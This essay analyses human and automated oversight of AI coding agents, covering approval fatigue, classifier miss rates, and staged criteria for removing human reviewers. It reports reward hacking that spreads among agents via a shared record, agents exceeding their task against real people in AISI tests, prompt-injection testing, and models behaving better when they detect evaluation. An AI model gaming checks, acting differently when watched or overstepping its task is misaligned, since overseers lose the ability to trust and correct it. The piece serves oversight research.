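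A coding agent works in a loop. The user asks for something, such as a fix for a bug, and a language model picks an action: reading a file, editing it or running a command. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. People can check this work at several points:

- They can approve single actions before the agent takes them, such as deleting a folder or sending data to another computer.
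- They can review finished work, such as a set of changes to a program, before anyone uses it.
- They can sample the logs of what agents did and look for trouble afterwards.
- They can authorise a release, either of the finished software to customers or of a new AI model to its users.

Only a reviewer who approves individual actions can stop an agent from deleting the wrong files. Someone who reviews finished code steps in later but can see how the pieces fit together. Sampling logs works best for errors that recur. If someone reads 5% of the logs, a one-off error has a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. An error that agents repeat 100 times has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, though probably after most of the damage has been done.

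### Fewer approval prompts

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

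An approval rate alone can't show whether users read what they approve. If 97% of requests are harmless, an attentive user should approve 97% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read some things. But people have preferences about how to do a job, so a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

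Experienced users more often let an agent run without any manual approval. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users did so in about 20% of sessions and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but intervene more often when something looks wrong. Anthropic cautioned, in text that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, that the default settings required manual approval, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the product to suit a preference for more independence.

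The human check had therefore weakened well before Anthropic replaced it, much as look-outs had already disappeared from many ships at night. This affects what a replacement can fairly be compared with. The IMO compared a sole look-out with the watch the rules describe, while Anthropic set out to test whether its software was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a much easier standard to meet.

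### One dangerous command per session

To measure that standard, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, the software that now replaces the user's approval.

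Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often each caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the tester to the software catches another 6 in 1,053, or about 0.6%, while adding the software to the tester catches another 800, or 76%. Nobody had equivalent figures for guards, firemen or conductors.

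Commands that look harmless to a classifier apparently tend to look harmless to people as well. If the misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught 6. They missed 86% of all the commands and 95% of those 116. The formulas in the nuclear engineers' handbook give 88% for moderate dependence and 93% for high dependence, so the result is closest to high.

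The experiment also provides the best evidence of fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

Testers had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to sell. A careful engineer would surely do better than 13.6%, but motivation would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap. The case for keeping a person on every prompt now depends on making prompts rarer, explaining them better or reserving them for people who have time to read them.

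### How often the software misses

Auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to decide whether to allow or block an action. A fast filter checks each action that could do real harm, and a slower second stage with written reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the two stages together missed 17%, while the filter alone missed 6.6%.

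Anthropic accepted this trade-off because users who face constant interruptions turn the protection off, as ships' officers do with the bridge alarm. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, about 9 of them counted in the 17%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

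Other tests gave very different results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test of an early version found a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had authorised. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell to 7%.

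| What the dangerous actions were | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 128 ambiguous scenarios, early version | 81% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, improved version | 7% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |

The software does well when the command itself is alarming and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic found the same pattern in the cases its classifier missed. The classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A human check has most to add when the danger depends on intent, because only the user knows what they meant. The experiment with 1,053 testers could hardly measure this benefit, because the testers were not working on their own projects.

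Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode and may choose it according to the job, so this comparison has the same weakness as the British injury rates for trains with and without guards. It also covers only flagged sessions. If auto-mode sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, both modes would have the same rate of harm across all sessions.

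OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed area with limited access to files and the internet, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. With *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent answers these requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often as a result. Of 10,000 typical actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and refuses 7. In four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in three it stops to ask the user.

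The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in real use, a higher rate than that of the supposedly fatigued Claude Code users. This is another reason not to judge reviewers by their approval rates. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security and is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

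Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its software also returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

### Reviewing finished code

Human reviewers have a growing amount of finished code to check. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026, Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Companies increasingly use AI to review code as well as write it.

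There is less evidence on the results than on single actions. Daniel Vaughan (2026), a software engineer who writes about Codex, describes a study of code smells, signs of poor structure that make a program harder to maintain. They were present in 69–76% of cases when only people reviewed the code and in 78–94% when AI took part. Teams that use AI to review code probably also use it to write code, so the difference may come from the code rather than the review. To separate the two, researchers would have to plant known errors in code changes and give the same changes to both kinds of reviewer.

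The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewer can see. OpenAI found that its model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the program than when it saw only the changed lines. A person who only skims the changed lines is missing the same information.

At least one large company has temporarily strengthened human review. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's shopping site had several serious failures in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that prevented customers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes they had made with AI. According to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), Amazon denied this and said that only one of the incidents it had discussed involved AI, and none involved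 code that AI had written. But NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. During the reset, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

Amazon says the incident involving AI happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information. If so, a second reviewer would help only by questioning that information, since a reviewer who also trusted it would approve the same wrong change. Amazon could also have used the 90 days of double review to count the serious errors that only the second reviewer caught. Without that count, it would have had little basis for deciding whether to keep the rule after the 90 days.

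During a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. Reading the logs afterwards would not have protected those people. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this type. Before resuming them, it restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

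### When one model checks another

Replacing a human reviewer with a model again raises the question of how independent the second checker is from the first. Radiologists trained in different hospitals have at least some different habits, whereas two copies of a model have identical training, and even models from rival companies learn from much of the same text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one standard benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes. So did the more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that the problem may not fade as models improve. The 60% figure is not the rate at which an AI reviewer would miss an AI worker's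 mistake, because the models in the study are now old and answering a question is a different task from judging another model's answer.

Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports on a study of 248,641 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from their own company's product than on code from another's. They may overlook the same kinds of errors that the product makes, or the code may already have followed the style they prefer. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the bugs that each reviewer missed and that later caused trouble, rather than the comments.

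For now, the two companies handle the reviewer's independence differently. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, and found that the classifier performed better without them. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent whose only job is to judge the request. Neither arrangement removes the similarities that the reviewer and the working agent have from training.

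*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experimental study of agents that influence each other. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat by making their code pass in a way their instructions forbade. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

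When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' earlier work. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it showed a cheat that the automated check had accepted, 94% did. Testing each agent separately would therefore have underestimated the cheating rate in the last case by a factor of more than ten. Engineers would call this a common-mode error, because the shared record could affect every agent, as volcanic ash can stop every engine on an aircraft.

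In one of the experiments, Vaid replaced the automated check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it used the same model as the agents that wrote them. This is encouraging, because a model that breaks a rule while trying to finish a task can evidently recognise the breach when its only task is to judge. The result does not show that the model would recognise an honest mistake of a kind it makes itself.

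Catching cheats also did less good than the reviewer's catch rate suggests, because the rejected cheats stayed in the record and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated too. A reviewer of agents' work can catch an error and still leave it where other agents will copy it, whereas a guard who stops a train for a trapped passenger does not make the next driver careless. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the spread.

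Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater's work and no warning. That number fell to 12 with one warning in the team's chat and to 2 with two warnings. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance helped only partly, cutting copying from 96% to 68%.

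These results come from programming problems that nobody could solve honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and in networks of 256 agents, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. An operator therefore can't assume its own agents would behave like gpt-5.6-luna, but testing them one at a time won't show how they behave in a team.

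### Agents that change every few months

AI agents change too quickly to be studied for years, the way a mine can study a driverless truck or a railway can study a one-person crew. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested coding agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic noted could change the results.

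For 720 attempts without a success, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and if repeats usually end the same way, the limit is nearer to 4%. Either limit applies only to the versions tested. The Swedish breast-screening trial has the same limitation, but it involved only one piece of software, whereas an agent's behaviour can change when the working model, the reviewing model or the rules that connect them are updated.

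One advantage agents have over trains and ships is that they produce data quickly. A large company's agents may take more actions in a week than a short-line railroad runs train-miles in a decade. But dangerous cases from real work with a known right answer are scarce, and Anthropic had 52 of them.

### Models that recognise a test

A ship's crew on its best behaviour for a trial cannot easily keep it up for two years and returns to its habits, but a model can behave differently in tests than in real jobs for as long as it can tell them apart.

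Many models can now tell, at least sometimes, when they are being evaluated. The research group Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do this, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

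Anthropic tried to measure how often models acted on the possibility that they were being tested, rather than just considering it, by examining their internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. This is a serious gap, because awareness that made a model more cautious would have very different consequences from awareness that didn't affect safety.

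One small experiment suggests how large the effect might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the same sentence cut the rate from 34% to 7%. If the model took the shortcut 7% of the time in tests and 34% of the time in real work, tests would understate the problem almost fivefold. The author calls the work very tentative. It used a single task, and a model that is told it is being tested may behave differently from one that guesses.

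AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider decline in how well AI systems can be monitored. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that let people or other software follow what an agent is doing are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. If models behave differently when tested, audits become less reliable, and oversight depends more on the monitoring that companies are now handing to other models.

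### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that directly requires human oversight of AI. This requirement covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. An ordinary coding agent is not in this category, so the Act does not require anyone to approve its commands.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced only one of their two kinds of error. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act sets no minimum share of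 errors that those people must catch.

The EU AI Act contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match may do the most harm.

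The word "separately" only partly addresses independence. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry can serve as a record of each check. Both people may look at the same blurred image beside the same computer-generated score, much as the driver and the conductor at Bushey relied on the same circuit. Hiding the score and the first person's verdict from the second would make the checks more independent, but the Act does not require this.

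These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

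## Criteria for removing an AI reviewer in stages

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 sets no test that a company must pass before reducing that oversight. Many companies have not yet reduced it far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

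Several groups have proposed giving agents more autonomy gradually. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ranks agents by level, starting with Level 0, where the AI only advises, and Level 1, where a person must approve each action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes, in general terms, reducing human intervention as agents prove consistent and predictable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a companion report on agents, which recommends that autonomy be "earned rather than granted by default". It also concludes that governance lags behind how companies actually grant autonomy.

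Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, give the most specific rule in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). They divide an agent's work into skills and count how often a person has to correct each one. A skill moves up a level if its correction rate is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three batches earlier, and if a person authorises the move. Where there is a reliable automatic quality score, enough of the outputs must also pass it. A skill moves down automatically if quality drops.

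The main weakness of this rule is that a tiring reviewer also makes fewer corrections. Suppose an agent gets 4% of its outputs wrong throughout, and the reviewer corrects 90% of these errors at first but only 40% later. The correction rate falls from 3.6% to 1.6%, so the agent could move up without having improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend planting errors to check that the reviewer is still paying attention. A smaller flaw is that an agent that needed no corrections three batches ago cannot show a fall, so a perfect agent would never move up. Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of the agent's answers, as judged by another AI model, and did not test the promotion rule.

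### Before the reviewer leaves

The record of trains, mines and ships suggests further requirements, starting with a list of everything the reviewer does. MMA's risk assessment before Lac-Mégantic did not cover one person securing a parked train alone, and American railroads that removed firemen ran short of engineers, because firemen had been the trainee engineers. A person who reviews agents may also explain what a customer meant, notice that a request makes no sense, or learn the system well enough to repair it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of organisations where nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it. The list is complete enough when reviewers have checked it against a few weeks of their own work, and the company has either named a replacement for each item or recorded a decision to do without it.

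The company also needs to measure the reviewer's marginal catch rate, which is how often the reviewer prevents a serious error that would otherwise get through. When MPs asked how often an emergency on a British train needed a second trained person, none of the witnesses knew. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers showed that a company can measure this for agents. To meet this criterion, the company decides in advance how many extra serious errors it would accept without the reviewer, then shows with 95% confidence that the reviewer prevents fewer than that.

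Whatever replaces the reviewer has to work before the reviewer leaves, and somebody has to notice if it stops working. The train that ran away at Cajon Pass in 1996 had a device for braking from the rear, but the train left with an unresolved error message. A company can test whether a failure would be noticed by switching off its checking software without warning. The agents should then stop or go back to asking a person, and an alert should reach somebody who can fix the fault.

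Users should also not be able to bypass the replacement in the way that ships' officers do when they turn off the bridge alarm. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". Such commands can run almost any program, so approving them all removes most of the protection. Anthropic's auto mode ignores approval rules this broad.

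Some actions need limits that hold even when every check fails. After Lac-Mégantic, the Canadian investigators recommended physical defences such as derails for the same reason. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's auto mode is a category of actions that the software is designed never to approve, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside site. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For actions that can be undone, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes grouping an agent's steps so that an operator can reverse them together. A company meets this criterion when it has restored deleted data from its backups within a stated time, and when its agents lack permission to do anything irreversible and serious without a person.

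Finally, somebody must be able to respond in an emergency. At Helena, the crew reported the runaway train too late for anyone to warn the city. Whoever responds to a failing agent needs the authority and access to stop it, and enough knowledge of the system to decide what to do next. An unannounced drill at night or on a weekend would test all three. The responder passes if they stop the agents before the simulated fault would have done serious harm.

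### Enough evidence, and up-to-date evidence

The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm at stake. The IMO's trials of a lone officer at night involved about thirty ships, too few to learn much about collisions. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3*N* reviewed actions with no marginal catches to rule out a marginal-catch rate of 1 in *N*, and it needs that many for each class of risk. The actions should come from ordinary work, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

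Evidence also goes out of date. MMA did not reassess its one-person trains when its oil traffic grew. A company should write down in advance which changes invalidate its earlier results, including a new version of the agent or the checking software, a new tool, access to new data, and a new kind of task. The company meets the criterion if any such change automatically returns the work to an earlier stage. Agents that keep information from earlier sessions can also change without an update. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* therefore recommends monitoring that is independent of the agent's own reports.

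### After the reviewer leaves

Incident reports are useful only if people make them and others believe them. At Hayes & Harlington, staff doubted the passenger's account, which delayed the investigation. Customers and other outsiders need a way to report harm by an agent, and somebody outside the team should investigate before anyone dismisses a report. Each record should show whether a person reviewed the action, as Canadian accident reports had to show whether a train had a caboose. The company also needs the total numbers of reviewed and unreviewed actions to calculate an incident rate for each.

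The company must be able to bring the reviewer back. Railroads that had scrapped their cabooses could not easily bring back the crew members who rode in them. The triggers for restoring review should be specific, such as one serious error in a class of actions that no longer has a reviewer, and they should take effect without a manager's consent. The company also has to keep enough trained reviewers, which it can demonstrate by returning to full review for a day as an exercise.

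The person who approves each step should not gain from the money it saves. MMA largely decided for itself that one-person trains were safe enough, while officials who doubted this were unsure they could refuse. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers should not benefit when an agent's work is approved, and the same reasoning applies to a manager whose budget shrinks with each reviewer removed. An outsider may also see gaps the company has missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a Google DeepMind safety case for relying on human oversight without specifying how it would work in practice, and for relying on tests of the model alone, without evidence about the company's own processes. To meet this criterion, the approver needs access to the raw records, the power to refuse, and a duty to give reasons in writing. The FRA has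 similar powers over railroads that want to remove a conductor.

Published proposals for AI agents include four of these ten criteria: limits on irreversible actions, the ability to stop an agent, reassessment after changes, and automatic loss of autonomy. The other six criteria, and the specific tests for all ten, are inferences from the cases in transport, mining and medicine. Nobody appears to have tried the full set on AI agents.

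### Four stages

A company could apply the criteria in four stages. The stages are also an inference, although they resemble the published proposals.

| Stage | Entry test | Exit test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person reviews every action | The company has listed the reviewer's functions, started running the replacement, and fixed a tolerance for each risk class | Marginal catches in a class are rare enough to meet its tolerance, and reviewers catch a minimum share of planted errors |
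| 2. A person reviews only the riskier classes | The class to be released has passed stage 1, the backups work, and the emergency responder has passed a drill | Errors stay within the tolerance for a period fixed in advance, and an audit finds no high-risk actions in the released class |
| 3. A person reviews a random sample, including planted errors | Each class that moves to sampling has passed stages 1 and 2 | The sample shows no rise in errors, reviewers still catch planted ones, and the company has reassessed at least one model update |
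| 4. A person reviews exceptions only | The independent approver has accepted the earlier results, and a practice return to full review has worked | There is no further stage, but a trigger or a major change sends the work back |

The first stage has to keep the two checks separate. For each action, the software records its verdict before the reviewer decides, and the reviewer does not see it. The action goes ahead only if both approve. When the reviewer refuses something that the software allowed, a third person, who does not know which check refused the action, judges whether it would have done serious harm and whether a later safeguard, such as an automated test, would have stopped it. The refusal counts as a marginal catch if the action would have done serious harm and no later safeguard would have stopped it.

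To sort actions by risk, a company could adapt a scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions. A score of 0 meant a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, Singapore's official framework for agents gives four reasons to ask a person: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. The software that sorts the actions becomes a safeguard itself, because a dangerous action labelled as low-risk will never reach a reviewer. The second stage therefore ends with an audit of the labels.

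Random sampling gives little direct protection. Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions a week, a reviewer checks 5% of them, and a model update raises the rate of serious errors to 1 in 1,000. On average, the sample will include one of these errors every two weeks. A reviewer who catches half of the errors in the sample will take about four weeks to find the first, and by then the agents will have made about 40. The company should therefore use sampling only for classes of action where it can tolerate or reverse that much damage.

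In the last stage, the reviewer sees only the cases that the agent or the software flags, much as an engineer ashore sees only the faults that a ship's system reports. Nobody would learn which cases the software failed to flag. A company could check for missed cases by returning to full review for one week each quarter.

### Planting errors

Airports have used planted errors for years. Screening machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. Many countries require this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The planted images also give screeners practice. People are worse at spotting things that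 rarely appear, and a screener might otherwise never see a bomb.

The main difficulty is making the images realistic. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. But other screeners judged that 34% of the images looked wrong, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They judged that 65% looked wrong when the threat was added to loose items in a tray. Screeners who recognise a fake may score well without being good at finding real weapons.

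*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for testing an AI's judgement in science. The tester works out the correct answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces one known error. The tester then compares how the AI performs under neutral instructions with how it performs when explicitly told to audit the work. A company could adapt this to its human reviewers by telling only some of them to look for mistakes. It should use the neutral result as their catch rate, since those conditions are closer to ordinary work. The gap between the two results would show how much the catch rate could improve if reviewers paid full attention.

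The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An agent can make the same kind of error by failing to back up a database before changing it. Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers, and a company testing its reviewers will have the same problem.

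People often do badly on such tests:

- In a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings, according to *EduPanel* (2026). They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.
- *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only a little.
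- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the basic tests. They fixed 28% of these faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results.

The last study also suggests that a company should not rely on reviewers' confidence. In 79% of the cases where programmers missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Programmers who often used AI agents did no better than the others.

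Alertness may also fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the effect is real, each planted error makes the reviewer more careful for a while. Reviewers would then catch a larger share of errors during planting than without it, so a company that stops planting errors should not assume that the measured catch rate will hold.

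A planted command must do nothing if the reviewer approves it, and the company must remove any planted fault from finished code before release. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different job for a while, or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted and keeping individual scores out of pay decisions would reduce both risks.

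### A team with 10,000 actions a week

Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions a week and a person approves each one. At 30 seconds per approval, this takes about 83 hours a week, or two full-time reviewers. The team also runs checking software, and will accept at most 1 extra serious error per 10,000 actions if the reviewers leave. Allowing one extra serious error a week is generous, so this limit would suit only errors that the team can repair.

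If the reviewers make no marginal catches in 30,000 actions, which takes three weeks, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the marginal catch rate at 1 in 10,000, which is the tolerance. Even if the true rate were a third of that, 1 in 30,000, the reviewers would make at least one marginal catch 63% of the time. The team would then need to extend the test to about 47,000 actions in total, with no second catch. It should adopt that rule before it starts, because allowing a second attempt raises the chance of wrongly passing from 5% to nearly 8% when the true rate is exactly at the tolerance.

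| Situation | Reviewed actions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Reviewers miss half the errors, and the team compares the result with perfect review | 60,000 | 6 weeks |
| Model update halfway through week two | 30,000 after the update | 4½ weeks in all |
| Tolerance of 1 in a million | 3 million | Nearly 6 years |

#### A reviewer who misses half the errors

How many actions are enough depends on what the team is comparing. If the reviewers miss half the errors that get past the software, those errors already cause harm and will continue to after the reviewers leave. Removing the reviewers adds only the half they catch, so 30,000 actions are still enough to bound the increase in errors from today's level.

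But the team may want to know how many serious errors get past its software in total, including those its reviewers miss. Finding none is then weaker evidence, because reviewers had a 50% chance of missing each error, and the team needs 60,000 actions. This is the right comparison if the team could improve the review instead of abolishing it. The team has to estimate the 50% by planting errors. If its reviewers caught 30 out of 60, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 37%, which would raise the requirement to about 81,000 actions.

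The planted errors should be ones that the software lets through. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software had allowed (about 5%). With reviewers like these, the team would need about 580,000 actions, which would take more than a year. If the reviewers caught nothing in three weeks, the team would know that they were adding little, but would know hardly anything about whether the agents were safe.

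#### A model update in week two

If the model changes halfway through the second week, the team has reviewed 15,000 actions from the old version. By the end of the third week, it has also reviewed 15,000 from the new version. On their own, the new version's actions are only enough to rule out rates above 1 in 5,000, so the team has to continue until the middle of the fifth week to reach 30,000. If the model changes every two weeks, no version reaches 30,000 actions and the team can never finish.

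The team could delay updates until the test is over, or pool its results with other teams that use the same version for the same work. It could also give the new version a set of old tasks and compare the errors. That would be quicker but would provide weaker evidence, because the new model might recognise the tasks as a test.

#### One in a million

For an error that could ruin the company or kill somebody, even a rate of 1 in a million actions might be too high. To show that the rate is below that, a team handling 10,000 actions a week would need 300 weeks without a marginal catch, and no model would stay in use that long.

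The basic case can conceal the same problem. Suppose that 9,900 of the weekly actions are routine and 100 could damage a live database. After three weeks, the team has about 30,000 routine actions but only 300 dangerous ones, which are enough to exclude only rates above 1 in 100. The team can stop reviewing the routine actions and keep reviewing the dangerous ones. If each dangerous action takes ten minutes to review, the total is about 17 hours a week instead of 83.

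### Remove sooner, never remove, or decide by task

Some people may object that these criteria keep a failing safeguard in place too long. A tired reviewer who approves everything gives false assurance, and others may take less care because they trust the review. The evidence for this is strong. Anthropic's testers missed a larger share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs.

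Fatigue is a good reason to add checking software immediately, but adding it does not require removing the person. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers still caught a few commands that the software had allowed. Removing the person saves time but by itself makes the system slightly less safe.

The argument for moving quickly is stronger where constant prompts lead users to switch off all protection, as some Claude Code users have done. Waiting risks more individual users doing the same. A company that controls its employees' settings can prevent this, so it has less reason to hurry. Mitchell and colleagues would rather improve the review with breaks, rotation between tasks, and fewer but more important decisions. They have not tested these remedies on people who review agents. A company could test the last of these by giving one group of reviewers every action and another only the dangerous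 ones, with the same errors planted for both.

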